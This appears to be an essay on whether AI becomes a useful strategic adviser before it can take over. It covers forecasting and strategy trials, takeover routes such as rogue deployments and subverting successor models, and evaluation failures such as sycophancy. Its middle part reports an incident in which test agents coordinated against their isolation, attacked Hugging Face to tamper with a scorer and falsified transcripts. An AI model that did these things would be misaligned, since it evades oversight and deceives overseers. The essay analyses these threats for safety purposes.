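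Causal forecasts are harder still. Suppose laboratories usually pause after a dangerous incident. An AI could then correctly predict more trouble in the months after a pause than in other months, even if every pause reduced the danger. Someone who treated this prediction as advice would wrongly conclude that pausing is harmful. One remedy is to have the AI forecast the danger under many combinations of circumstances, then compare cases that differ only in whether the laboratory pauses. An AI could work through all 1,024 combinations of ten yes-or-no circumstances, which no human team would do. The answer will still be misleading if the AI leaves out a circumstance that matters. Astral Codex Ten reports that at least one company does something similar, but no study has shown how well it works.

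FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* uses almost the same case, a policymaker deciding whether to back a legislative pause on frontier AI training. FutureSearch says its system can give causal forecasts when one person makes the decision, the system has the full context, the decision comes soon, and the decision is hard to reverse. A laboratory head's decision this week on whether to publish a model's weights could meet all four conditions. A treaty negotiation between two governments would fail the first, and it might fail the second because each government could withhold information the system needs. FutureSearch sells this product, so its claim to have validated the forecasts needs independent confirmation.

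Researchers can use games to test causal forecasts properly. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. An AI reads a report on the state of a game and predicts what will happen, and the game then continues. The researchers can also return to the same moment, change one thing and run the game again to see what the change caused. They can produce rare disasters as often as they need them. The method could show whether an AI that is good at ordinary forecasts is also good at predicting the effects of a decision, although a good score would not prove that the AI understands real governments. The method might also be used to train AI, which would help with the shortage of feedback on strategy.

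AI systems are particularly weak at forecasting AI progress. According to Astral Codex Ten, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated its speed every year. Their usual method, which starts from how often something has happened before and adjusts a little, may not suit a field that changes this fast. Some experts instead think the misses come from one large error, because AI abilities tend to rise together and a forecaster who underestimates the trend gets many questions wrong at once. Telling an AI to assume fast progress doesn't seem to help, since it raises its estimates on every AI-related question without working out what would follow. This weakness could be dangerous in an adviser, because an AI that underestimates the next model will also tend to overestimate how well existing safeguards will hold against it.

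AI systems have almost no track record on long-range forecasts. The Metaculus Cup covers about four months. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a trial in which FutureSearch's system spent five minutes researching whether the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The system put the chance at 7% and gave a sensible explanation, but nobody can score that answer for years. A forecaster at Mantic, another AI forecasting company, told the Hindustan Times that he thinks people still have an advantage over periods of years, though competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to test this rigorously.

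### Business strategy and the Aristotle trial

Companies make many strategic decisions, so business research offers more evidence than international politics does. Earlier work found that language models could match entrepreneurs and investors at assessing ideas for new companies. The 2026 special issue of *Strategy Science* tests how models handle a wider range of strategic tasks and whether they improve people's decisions.

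*Beyond Black Boxes* reports the largest trial. In December 2024, researchers asked 976 managers, recruited online in the United States and Britain, to plan a profitable technology company that would halve restaurants' food waste within five years. Each manager watched a short video on how to build a strategy from an explicit theory of cause and effect, wrote a plan alone, and then revised it in one of three randomly assigned groups. One group revised without help, another could consult GPT-4o through an ordinary chat window, and the third used Aristotle, a system built from several copies of GPT-4o with different roles. The full Aristotle has ten such assistants, but the trial used a version with three: one to suggest theories, one to coach the user, and one to pass each request to the right assistant.

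Two experts then scored all the plans from 1 to 5 without knowing which group had written them. Managers with plain GPT-4o raised their plans' scores by 0.255 points more than managers without help did, and raised the experts' estimate of the plans' chance of success by 6.2 percentage points more. Aristotle, the system designed for strategy, brought no significant gain on either measure.

Both tools made managers more confident. On a scale from 1 to 7, confidence rose by 0.205 points more with GPT-4o and 0.229 points more with Aristotle than without help. Aristotle's users became more confident in plans that were, on average, no better. Managers with a doctorate raised their estimate of success by 8.4 percentage points more with Aristotle than when working alone, again without a significant gain in quality. Many of these managers asked Aristotle only one question.

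Aristotle seemed to help managers with at least ten years' experience, whose plans improved by 0.421 points more than those of similar managers working alone. This result is only just statistically significant and comes from a subgroup of 184 people split across three groups, so it is tentative and worth following up. *Beyond Black Boxes* describes these managers as improving "without confidence inflation", but in its figures, their confidence rose by 0.385 points more than in the group without help.

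Nobody founded any of these companies, so the trial measured what experts thought of the plans, not whether the plans would work. Newer AI models also graded the plans. Across the original plans, their grades broadly agreed with the experts', but the AI graders gave Aristotle users' plans a slightly higher chance of success and the experts did not. The difference was only half a percentage point, but it shows why using AI grades to train strategic judgement is risky. A developer could raise the grades without improving what experts value or the companies' results.

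GPT-4o is also old now, so the trial is weak evidence about how good today's best models are at strategy. It is better evidence about how people use advice. A manager who accepts a strong adviser's first answer benefits less than a manager who questions it, and current models don't remove that problem.

*Can AI Do Strategy?* summarises other studies from the same issue. In one, machine-learning models predicted how the stock market would react to acquisitions better than human decision-makers did, a task with thousands of past cases to learn from. In another, people who worked with a language model considered more aspects of a strategic problem but each in less depth, and their foresight did not improve.

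One study compared how well people and eight language models match a business problem to a useful precedent. The models rarely missed a good analogy but often added bad ones. People missed many good analogies but seldom chose bad ones. This suggests that officials thinking about AI treaties could ask a model for every historical parallel it can find, then use their own judgement to discard most of them.

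Allen and McDonald's benchmark comes closest to measuring strategic skill itself. It tests models in a business simulation with uncertainty, delayed feedback and irreversible moves. The models had made impressive gains in strategic decision-making overall, but the most advanced ones had become worse at managing uncertainty. If this holds up, it counts against the idea that every part of strategic competence improves with general capability. An AI adviser could get better at making plans but worse at noticing how little it knows.

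In a debate published with these studies, the strategy scholar Teppo Felin argues that AI can't do strategy because it recombines patterns from the past, whereas strategists must imagine a future that differs from it. The forecasting results count against the broadest form of this claim, since AIs now predict many events well that have no exact precedent. But they don't refute it for the fourth level, where someone has to see the problem in a new way. Felipe Csaszar, another contributor, thinks the decisive question is whether people can make strategy verifiable enough for AI to learn which present actions lead to a better future. This fits the training explanation. If he is right, the lag depends partly on how much effort people put into building good tests.

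### Research judgement

Research projects allow a closer comparison of technical skill and judgement, because each project needs both. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the research questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the original papers judged the results and rejected both. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

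The training explanation predicts this pattern, since a computer can check whether code runs but not whether a study answers an interesting question well. But two projects is a very small sample, and the judges had already formed their own views of how to answer the questions. Stronger models have also appeared since July.

*Research acceleration* (September 2026) offers some further evidence that strategic judgement lags technical skill. It reports that OpenAI's automated research intern carries out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction, and that "people still set our research priorities". This evidence is limited because a company might not want to hand over that decision even to an AI that is good at choosing priorities.

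Choosing research priorities is also only part of strategy. A researcher who picks the wrong experiment usually finds out within weeks. An adviser on international agreements has to wait longer to learn whether the advice was good, and other parties can change their behaviour to defeat it. So if AIs turn out to have poor research judgement, their judgement on such agreements is probably no better, but good research judgement would not be enough to show that they can advise well on agreements.

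### Crises, AI policy and the limits of measurement

Advice in a crisis is harder to measure than any of this. Allen and McDonald's simulation leaves out competition between rivals, internal politics and ethical dilemmas, and the models they tested could not act as agents. An adviser to a government facing a runaway AI or a military stand-off would have to deal with all three missing features, but might not need to act as an agent.

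Researchers could test strategic advice in a crisis simulation by giving half the teams an AI adviser and the other half an experienced official, then comparing how the crises end. But they would need to decide what counts as a good ending. A team that avoids war by conceding everything may do well on one measure and badly on another. The result would also depend on how the simulated enemy behaves. If it always backs down, an adviser who recommends standing firm will look wise, even though a real enemy may not back down.

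Questions about AI policy combine most of the difficulties. Deciding whether a government should license large training runs requires predicting, often several years ahead, how fast AI will progress, how companies would respond to the rule, and what would happen without it. A test that asks models for the "right" policy would mostly measure whether they agree with whoever wrote the answers. Testing the separate predictions behind a recommendation would be more informative, and many of those predictions would prove right or wrong within months.

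AI forecasts of well-defined public events a few months away are already roughly as good as those of good human forecasters, and far cheaper. When searching for precedents, models miss fewer good ones than people do but include more bad ones. In tests so far, AIs have done poorly at conditional forecasts and at forecasting AI progress, though the best human forecasters have also underestimated AI progress.

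Nobody has yet been able to measure how well today's AIs forecast over several years, or whether a laboratory or government that takes their strategic advice handles AI risk better. The advice threshold depends mainly on whether the advice helps in this way. An AI could pass the threshold before anyone had evidence that it had, and people would then have to decide how far to trust its advice without a track record.

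## What a takeover needs besides strategic judgement

Besides strategic judgement, a takeover needs abilities that an adviser can do without, and AIs are improving very quickly at some of them. If those abilities can make up for poor strategic judgement, an AI could become capable of taking over while its strategic advice is still mediocre.

### Six requirements

A takeover needs an aim that lasts. Many AI agents work on one task and then stop, and the next copy starts with no memory of it. For a plan to continue for months, each copy must either get the aim from training or pick it up from notes that earlier copies left. An adviser doesn't need a lasting aim, because a fresh copy can answer each question about a treaty without caring whether anyone signs it. It may also be hard to keep an aim stable. In his essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt wants trusted AIs to stay aligned through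 the equivalent of decades of human work, even as ideas spread among them and they learn more about their situation. A group of misaligned AIs would have the same trouble keeping its members committed to a takeover.

The AI must also conceal what it is doing until it is strong enough to win openly. Weakness at hidden reasoning therefore limits how well it can scheme, as the LessWrong model of early handoff assumes. An honest adviser does not need hidden reasoning, and people can check its advice more easily if it shows its working.

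A takeover would probably be too much work for one copy of a model, so it would need many copies that divide up the work and don't report each other. This is easier for copies of the same model, since they have the same training and tend to reason alike. Many copies can also improve strategic advice, for example when a thousand of them criticise a plan, but in that case the laboratory sets them to work together and can read what they write to each other.

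To take over, an AI would also need computing power, money and eventually some form of physical power. One commenter on *Not all capabilities will be created equal* doubted that even the most strategically capable groups of people are very powerful without a lot of resources, but agreed that an AI with better strategy than people and $10 billion could do "a fair bit of damage". An AI adviser can leave the spending to the people it advises, but it may need access to information. For example, it can't say much about a laboratory's safeguards unless it knows what they are, and that knowledge would also help it defeat them.

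Somebody then has to carry out the plan, perhaps over years, and recover when parts of it fail. An adviser has to foresee these failures but can leave other people to deal with them. The tasks that AIs can complete on their own are getting longer, but most are still far shorter than a political campaign or a war.

Finally, the AI has to survive the human response. People who discover a takeover attempt can disconnect servers, lock up the model's weights and call in the army. The AI would need copies they can't reach, or people so dependent on it that they hesitate to turn it off. An AI can give good advice without either, and an adviser is safer to use if people can shut it down.

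An adviser needs good judgement and some information. A takeover needs much more, but good advice won't necessarily come first, because developers are already supplying several of the other requirements for commercial reasons. Customers want agents that persist at difficult tasks, cooperate with other agents, and have access to company systems. Developers can build such agents without working out how to train strategic judgement. But customers have no reason to pay for concealment or survival.

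### Four routes to power

How much judgement an AI would need to take over depends on its route. The table compares the judgement needed for four routes with the judgement needed to give good advice on a treaty between rival governments. The ratings are rough because nobody has measured these requirements.

| Route | Strategic judgement needed | Compared with advice on a treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Outplanning people in open conflict | Very high, because governments and armies adapt | More |
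| Shaping successor models | Knowledge of one laboratory's habits and safeguards | Probably less |
| Gaining political influence | A good understanding of leaders and institutions | About the same |
| Winning by speed and numbers | Enough to pick an ordinary plan and keep repeating it | Less, if people respond slowly |

In an open conflict, the AI's opponents know they are under attack, so they can change their plans, mislead the AI and join forces against it. To beat them, the AI would need nearly every capability listed in *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, from predicting groups of people to planning over years. It could probably have given excellent advice long before it reached that point. The AI might need less of this judgement if its technological lead gave it robots or weapons that people couldn't resist.

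An AI that does AI research could take over more quietly. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (August 2026), by Ajeya Cotra of METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, describes one version. AI agents first set up a "rogue deployment", meaning copies that keep running on an AI company's computers without the company's knowledge. They bring newer and more capable models into the group, try to align them with the group's interests, and weaken the company's security and monitoring. As the company hands over more of its work to AI, the group gains control of the company and of future AI development. By then governments and armies may depend on these systems, which would let the group seize hard power.

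The first agents in this story need to understand software and one company's routines, but not how to defeat a government, because a later model can work that out. People also do much of what the takeover requires by continuing to pay for computers and train better models.

A weak point of the plan is that the agents must pass on their aims to a successor, and Greenblatt has noted that they would then face the alignment problem that people face now. The problem might be easier for them if ordinary training tends to produce the aims they already have, since they would then only have to stop people from correcting it. The successor might also not be a good enough strategist. *Not all capabilities will be created equal* mentions the possibility that AIs improving themselves very fast would learn about people almost entirely from records, without dealing with them in real time, and so never become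 superhuman at strategy, but its author doesn't find this plausible.

Political influence needs more judgement from the start. An AI trying to gain power in a ministry must know which officials matter, what they want and when they will listen. Good political advice requires the same knowledge, so AI should become capable of both at about the same time. (How well an AI can persuade its own overseers is a separate matter.) But an AI may become influential without being good at politics if a busy organisation keeps giving it more work and comes to depend on it. The last part of Cotra's story relies on this kind of dependence.

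The remaining route is to try ordinary plans many times. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of breaking into a valuable computer system. If 700 agents each try once and their attempts are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁷⁰⁰, or about 99.9%. Real attempts aren't independent, since a defence that stops one agent may stop them all, and a failed attempt may alert the defenders. Even so, making many attempts can make up for a great deal of missing skill.

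Speed and numbers are most useful when success is easy to recognise, which is also when training works best. If an agent breaks into a computer, its success is clear at once. Speed and numbers help an adviser much less. An AI could write 700 different treaties, but someone would have to choose the best one, and it might take years to find out whether they had chosen well.

Greenblatt is concerned that AIs' structural advantages might let them have a vastly superhuman effect on the world before they are good enough to take over safety work. Very dangerous things could then happen before a handoff became possible. Even physical power might not require much judgement. He and Larsen suggest in their roadmap that people may find it particularly easy to check AI work on building robot armies. If so, developers could train AIs to do this work well while those AIs still gave poor advice on what the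 armies were for.

An AI that relies on speed and numbers has to win before people organise against it. It may break into thousands of computers and still not know how to keep power stations running or stop soldiers from destroying its data centres. It also gets only a few chances to learn how governments respond to a takeover. Speed and numbers alone seem more likely to lead to a disaster from which people recover than to a lasting takeover. They are more dangerous if the AI also controls its successor models, because it then only has to hold out until one of them is a better strategist.

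### How the order could reverse

An AI needs only one route to work, so the takeover threshold is the lowest level at which any of them has a non-trivial chance of success:

**takeover threshold = min(open conflict, successor models, political influence, speed and numbers)**

Suppose useful advice on a treaty requires judgement of 100 on some scale, while shaping a successor requires research skill of 110 but judgement of only 70. A model with research skill of 115 and judgement of 80 could then take the successor route and still be a poor adviser. One with research skill of 100 and judgement of 100 would be a useful adviser that couldn't take that route. (The numbers are invented.)

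Greenblatt points out that a takeover may not require every ability needed to automate safety work, so AI could become capable of a takeover first, though he thinks this unlikely. Most strategic advice has to meet a lower standard than automated safety work. AI is therefore most likely to be capable of a takeover before it can give the hardest kinds of advice, such as how to design an agreement that a rival can't cheat on.

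If the successor route is the easiest way to take over and needs little strategic judgement, developers gain little safety by keeping their models bad at strategy, which strengthens the case for training judgement early. Better judgement would let models give useful advice sooner without lowering the takeover threshold much. It might lower the threshold somewhat, because some of the improvement would carry over to scheming and the model would make fewer mistakes on any route. But developers would do more to raise the threshold by restricting what their research agents can access and checking how those agents train new models.

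### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a set of cybersecurity tasks. Each agent had to break into a specific program through a specific weakness and bring back a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. About a third of the tasks were impossible by accident, and training had taught the agents to keep trying anyway, according to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*.

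About 1,200 of the agents, which OpenAI meant to work in isolation, found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers and took full control of one, though 80,000 Hours says that neither Hugging Face's systems nor its customers suffered major damage.

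The agents seem to have wanted to cheat on the test. Within hours they had a method for working out the flag for any task, but they believed the automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject a flag they hadn't obtained in the intended way. So they organised several projects to fool the scorer or tamper with it. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal the answers.

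As METR understands it, OpenAI had never set up the check that worried the agents, so they could have just handed in their flags. They had some grounds for believing the check existed, because they had read the paper that describes the test, and they ran experiments to learn more about the scorer. But hundreds of them worked for days, and broke into another company, to get around a check that didn't exist. This would be a serious failure of judgement in an adviser, yet it did not stop the agents from carrying out a large attack.

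Their coordination was much more impressive. While it was active, one agent sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the message board. In METR's random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that started with this agent, directly or through others. Some agents risked failing their own tasks so that the group could learn something, and Cotra writes that agents often pressed one another to make such sacrifices. But *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, the version of the investigators' report on the forum LessWrong, describes one agent that refused to take part because it thought the activity was malicious.

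The incident also shows that an AI doesn't need hidden reasoning to scheme if nobody reads what it writes until afterwards. The agents wrote out much of their thinking in readable text, and METR's investigators later analysed about 1,300 transcripts of it. But OpenAI didn't notice the attack in time to stop it. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July, while OpenAI's alarm went off only on 19 July, after other agents had gained administrator access to one of its own computing clusters. Hidden reasoning would matter more in a takeover that lasted months, because people would have more time to read what the AI wrote.

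Agents can also alter the records people read. METR found that roughly 7% of the transcripts contained false entries, in which an agent had pretended to run one command while running another. These were small tests and easy to spot. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, writes that the agents were trying to fool the scorer and only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. But Cotra points out that the techniques the agents worked on would also affect the transcripts people review, and she couldn't rule out more extensive falsification that was harder to detect.

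Cotra says the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way" to a full takeover, compared with the cheating known from six months earlier. In the typical earlier case, a single agent edited a test so that its program would pass, or opened a file of answers. In the incident, more than a thousand agents were running research projects that lasted longer than any single agent. She thought agents would probably be able to establish a rogue deployment within six months, which is only the first step in her story.

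Her comparison helps show how quickly agents' behaviour has changed, but the percentage is an impression, and the second half of the way may be much harder than the first. The agents were trying to pass a test. To attempt a takeover, they would have needed a goal that extended beyond the test, and they would have had to hide from people for months. Cotra says they were not trying very hard "to be sneaky or play the long game", and thinks they easily could have been sneakier if they had set out to fool human investigators. This is plausible for a few days of log tampering, but nobody has seen agents sustain such deception for months while people looked for them.

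The attack also ended quickly. Most of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and 80,000 Hours says nobody knows why. The rest lost access to Hugging Face a day later, and OpenAI has since quarantined the model's weights. The attack therefore gives little evidence that the agents could survive a determined human response.

A lasting aim is harder to rule out, because similar behaviour appeared in other groups of agents. In May and June, OpenAI agents made around 17,000 edits to an obscure German programming wiki, which they used to share answers and ways of escaping their test environments. Greenblatt reports that OpenAI said agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. This doesn't show that one plan continued from May to July, because training may have given many copies the same tendency to band together and cheat. Each new group could then have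 started again without instructions from the last, so the tendency would persist without the agents steadily building up power.

METR has called for investigations that could settle some of this. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators would examine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the agents would have done something worse in different circumstances. METR's own investigation covered only 7–13 July in detail and left out the break-in at OpenAI.

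### Simulated attacks on company networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can attack simulated company networks without human help. It uses these simulations because real attacks involve dozens of steps across many computers and can take human experts days or weeks. Its first test, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. AISI reported that a newer version of that model had also completed a second test, "Cooling Tower", by May.

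AISI then built a harder test, "Zero Energy", with better security and no planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the test took five months to design, build and secure, and that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two models had solved it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the number of runs.

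| Simulated network | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for the older GPT-6 Astra. At the lower price, a million dollars would pay for almost 6,000 runs, so anyone who can run such a model without safeguards could probably afford to rely on speed and numbers. The models also did what AISI described as original security research, forming hypotheses and designing experiments to test them. This takes judgement,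 but the computers under attack give quick feedback on it.

The simulation was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards against hacking, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended, although they still had no login details. The network was small and had no human defenders. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. He added that it provides no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports. But The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as calling its findings "a floor, not a ceiling".

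The network tests measure what models can do when told to attack, but AISI has also studied what they do without permission. In September it reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that others will install) more often than earlier OpenAI models did. 80,000 Hours reports that in 10 of 122 runs of a cyber evaluation in AISI's own laboratory, agents took unsanctioned actions against real targets, and in one case tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. So newer models may be more inclined to exceed their instructions as well as better at hacking, though none of these results shows them using their access to gain lasting power.

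AISI plans to isolate the next version of Zero Energy better and to start some runs outside the network and others inside it. This should show more clearly how models get in and what they can do once inside. To learn whether they could stay, AISI would also have to test them against a security team trying to remove them.

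## Whether people can check strategic advice

People can see at once whether an attack on a computer has worked, but not whether strategic advice is any good. Even excellent advice is of limited use unless they can recognise it as excellent before they act on it. Suppose the adviser makes mistakes, and has perhaps learned in training to please its readers, but has no hostile aims. (Deliberate deception makes checking harder still.)

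### Producing, checking and carrying out

AI reduces the work of producing strategic advice much more than the work of checking it or carrying it out. It can draft a plan for a few dollars. It can help with checking, but a person still has to be convinced. It helps least with carrying out a plan when a laboratory has to give up revenue or a government has to get a treaty through parliament. These comparisons are rough.

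| Advice | Producing it | Checking it | Carrying it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fact that a plan overlooks | Takes wide reading | Cheap | Usually cheap |
| A flaw in a safeguard | Takes technical skill | Cheap, if engineers can try the attack | Moderate |
| A draft agreement between two laboratories | Takes knowledge of both sides | Moderate | Expensive |
| Whether to pause training | Easy to write, hard to get right | Very expensive | Very expensive |
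| Whether to trust a rival's promise | Easy to write, hard to get right | Very expensive | Cheap until the rival breaks it |

Suppose a laboratory's plan for shutting down a misbehaving model relies on an engineer who has left the company. An AI could notice this by comparing the plan with the staff list, and the head of security could confirm it with one phone call. She wouldn't need to know how the AI found the problem or whether it is generally reliable.

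A draft agreement between two laboratories takes longer to check, but they can divide the work. Each looks for terms that would hurt it and doesn't have to judge what the agreement does for the other. They can disagree about how dangerous AI is, as long as both prefer the deal to no deal. They are less likely to catch mistakes that hurt them both. If both wrongly believe that inspectors can detect a secret training run, neither has a reason to question a clause that depends on detecting one.

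Advice about whether to pause is much harder to check, because it compares two futures and only one of them will happen. A reader can confirm every fact in the memo and still not know whether the AI has weighed the facts properly or left out the most important one. Advice about whom to trust has the further difficulty that honest and deceptive rivals can have the same record. A rival that has kept ten small promises may be honest, or may be building up the trust it needs to break a large one.

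The cost of carrying out advice also depends on whether people believe it. Gans (2025), in *AI as Strategist*, extends a formal theory that defines strategy as "the smallest set of choices to optimally guide other choices". In his model a project consists of several decisions, each made by a different manager. A decision earns something if it is right in itself, and something more for each other decision that it fits:

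**revenue from a decision = α × (1 if it is right, otherwise 0) + the sum of γ × (1 if it fits another decision, otherwise 0)**

Here α is the value of getting a decision right, and γ is the value of its fit with a particular other decision. Suppose the heads of research and security at a laboratory must each prepare for either a pause or a launch, and the AI correctly advises a pause. Take α as 1 and γ as 3, which are invented numbers. If both heads follow the advice, the laboratory earns 8. If both ignore it and prepare for a launch, the laboratory earns 6, because their choices are wrong but still fit each other. If only one follows it, the laboratory earns 1. In this example, the laboratory does worse when the good advice convinces only one of the heads than when it convinces neither.

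Gans finds that formal control over decisions helps most when the strategist and the managers disagree and differ greatly in confidence. He presumes that AI will do best where data are plentiful and will struggle to be believed where decisions depend on judgement. An AI strategist would then need the least authority on the questions it analyses best, because people would come to agree with it anyway. The paper is a thought experiment that starts from what Gans calls a caricature of AI's abilities. But it suggests a danger, which is that people may be tempted to give an adviser authority when they can't check its advice, instead of waiting for everyone to agree.

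### Telling two advisers apart

If people can't check a piece of advice, they can look at the adviser's record. This works well for forecasting. Suppose two AI forecasters answer the same questions, and their mean Brier scores differ by 0.02. On a single question luck matters a great deal, so the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.2. The number of resolved questions needed to tell them apart at the 95% level is

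**n = (1.96 × 0.2 ÷ 0.02)² ≈ 384**

This is an illustration, and real questions often depend on one another, which raises the number needed. Even with 384 questions, a true difference of 0.02 would pass the test only about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting that difference would require about 785 questions.

The number of questions needed falls quickly as the difference between the forecasters grows. If one forecaster were worse by 0.1, about 15 questions would be enough. People can therefore identify a bad adviser fairly soon, but they need a long record to tell which of two good advisers is better.

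Strategic decisions don't provide such a record. A laboratory whose leaders make twenty major decisions a quarter would need almost five years to reach 384, and it would have replaced its AI adviser many times by then. Decisions also don't come with scores, and an average would hide the most important mistakes, since an adviser could be right about 383 decisions and wrong about the one that led the laboratory to train a model it couldn't contain.

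### Choosing among many plans

An AI can write a hundred plans almost as easily as one, so people could ask for a hundred and keep the best. How much they gain depends on how well they can judge a plan. Suppose that the true quality of the plans and the scores a checker gives them both follow a normal distribution, with correlation r. The plan with the highest score then has an expected quality of

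**r × E[max of n]**

where E[max of n] is the expected value of the largest of n random draws, in standard deviations above the average. For a hundred draws it is about 2.5. The table gives the expected quality of the chosen plan for a poor checker and a good one. It is an illustration, since nobody has measured r for strategic plans.

| Number of plans | Poor checker (r = 0.3) | Good checker (r = 0.8) |
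|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.46 | 1.23 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 1.16 | 3.1 |

A good checker choosing from ten plans does slightly better than a poor checker choosing from ten thousand. If this is roughly true of real plans, a laboratory would gain more by improving its checking than by generating more plans. Better checking would also help widen the gap between the point where AI can give useful advice and the point where it could take over, because people could get good advice from a less capable model without making that model better at seizing power.

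People who judge plans poorly are also likely to overrate the plan they choose. The best-looking of a hundred plans scores about 2.5 standard deviations above average, but if the correlation between score and true quality is 0.3, its true quality is on average only 0.75 standard deviations above. An executive who takes the score at face value will mistake a fairly good plan for a brilliant one.

A decision-maker could ask more people to check the advice. If twenty checkers' scores each have a correlation of 0.3 with the advice's true quality, and their errors are independent, their average score has a correlation of about 0.8 with it. But if half the variance in each checker's error is common to them all, that correlation is only about 0.4. Twenty copies of one AI will probably share many errors, and so will twenty executives who have read the same briefing.

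The formula also assumes that a checker's errors are unrelated to how the adviser produced the plans. If training has taught the adviser what its readers like, the highest-scoring plans may be the ones that flatter those readers most. Asking for more plans could then lead to a worse choice.

### Is evaluation easier than generation?

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano rejects Yudkowsky's view that people couldn't check an AI's contributions to alignment research. He argues that in almost every field of research and development, evaluating work is much easier than producing it. Yudkowsky denies that this holds for the plans he thinks survival depends on, which would have to rest on knowledge that people lack. John Wentworth denies that evaluating work is generally easier than producing it.

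Many cases support Christiano's view that evaluation is easier than generation. A mathematician can read a proof in an afternoon even if it took years to find, and a laboratory can test a chip in a week even if it took two years to design. If evaluation were as hard as generation, people would learn little from experts who know more than they do.

But some everyday work is easy to do and hard to check. Anyone can write a will that leaves everything to one person, but it is much harder to be sure that a fifty-page will drafted by someone else has no unintended effect. A person checking a document has to deal with whatever the drafter wrote, whereas he could keep to forms he understands if he were writing it himself.

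One example is enough to show that a plan has a flaw, but to show that it has no serious flaw, a checker has to rule out every way it might fail, including ways nobody has thought of. In chess, for example, a beginner can confirm that a move gives checkmate but may be unable to tell whether a grandmaster's quiet move is the best available.

Christiano's claim is convincing for strategic advice that consists of warnings or criticism. It is much less convincing for a recommendation to launch a model because the safeguards are adequate, which implies that no serious flaw remains. A recommendation to pause isn't easy to check either. Even if all the dangers it mentions are real, readers must also judge whether the pause would let a less careful competitor take the lead.

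Greenblatt takes a position between the two in his essay for Redwood Research. He accepts the assumption in the model of early handoff that checking a long conceptual project may not be much quicker than doing it. He adds that in philosophy and similar fields, no amount of extra effort gives a highly accurate answer. A laboratory with a large budget may therefore be unable to get a reliable assessment of its overall strategy, even though it can pay for more checking of its code.

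### Carlsmith on evaluation failures

Carlsmith lists evaluation failure as one of three core objections to using AI for AI safety. The other two are that AIs may sabotage the work and that AIs able to help may also be able to disempower people. Evaluation can fail even if the AI isn't plotting anything. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, gives three examples of how this happens, and each has a counterpart in strategic advice:

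- **Sycophancy.** The AI produces work that appeals to its evaluators' biases. An adviser might learn that a certain chief executive likes bold plans, and recommend boldness.
- **Reward hacking.** The AI gets a good score by cheating. If a laboratory asks for a plan to halve the number of safety incidents, the adviser might propose a narrower definition of "incident".
- **Cluelessness.** The evaluators can't tell what to think. A board might receive two persuasive memos, one for a pause and one against, and have no means of choosing between them.

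Carlsmith divides research by how people can evaluate it. In "number-go-up" work, they check whether a measurement has improved. In "normal science", they ask vaguer questions, such as whether an experiment was worth doing, but experiments and mathematics still constrain their answers. In "conceptual" research, they can evaluate the work only by thinking and arguing about it. Einstein's theory of relativity doesn't count as conceptual research, however much talent it took, because physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics.

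Carlsmith classes overall strategies and safety cases as conceptual, and people have a much weaker record of reaching agreement on conceptual questions than on biology or physics. He is less worried about several other uses of AI, including forecasting, cybersecurity and better ways to monitor computing power through chips. His account therefore gives reason to be optimistic about some strategic advice, but pessimistic about the decisions it is meant to inform.

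A board already has to assess plans written by its own staff. Carlsmith argues that an AI's plans may be harder to judge, because people usually know something about how a colleague works as well as what she has written. They may have good evidence that she is doing her best, and they have less evidence that an AI is.

He illustrates this with a detective who questions a suspect. The suspect gives a detailed and consistent alibi, and the detective believes it partly because he doubts that the suspect could invent so much detail. The same alibi from a superintelligence would prove very little. Strategy memos raise a similar problem long before AI reaches superintelligence. When a staff member hands in sixty carefully referenced pages, the length and care are some evidence that she spent weeks on the question. An AI can produce sixty such pages in minutes, so readers who judge by appearances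 will trust it too much.

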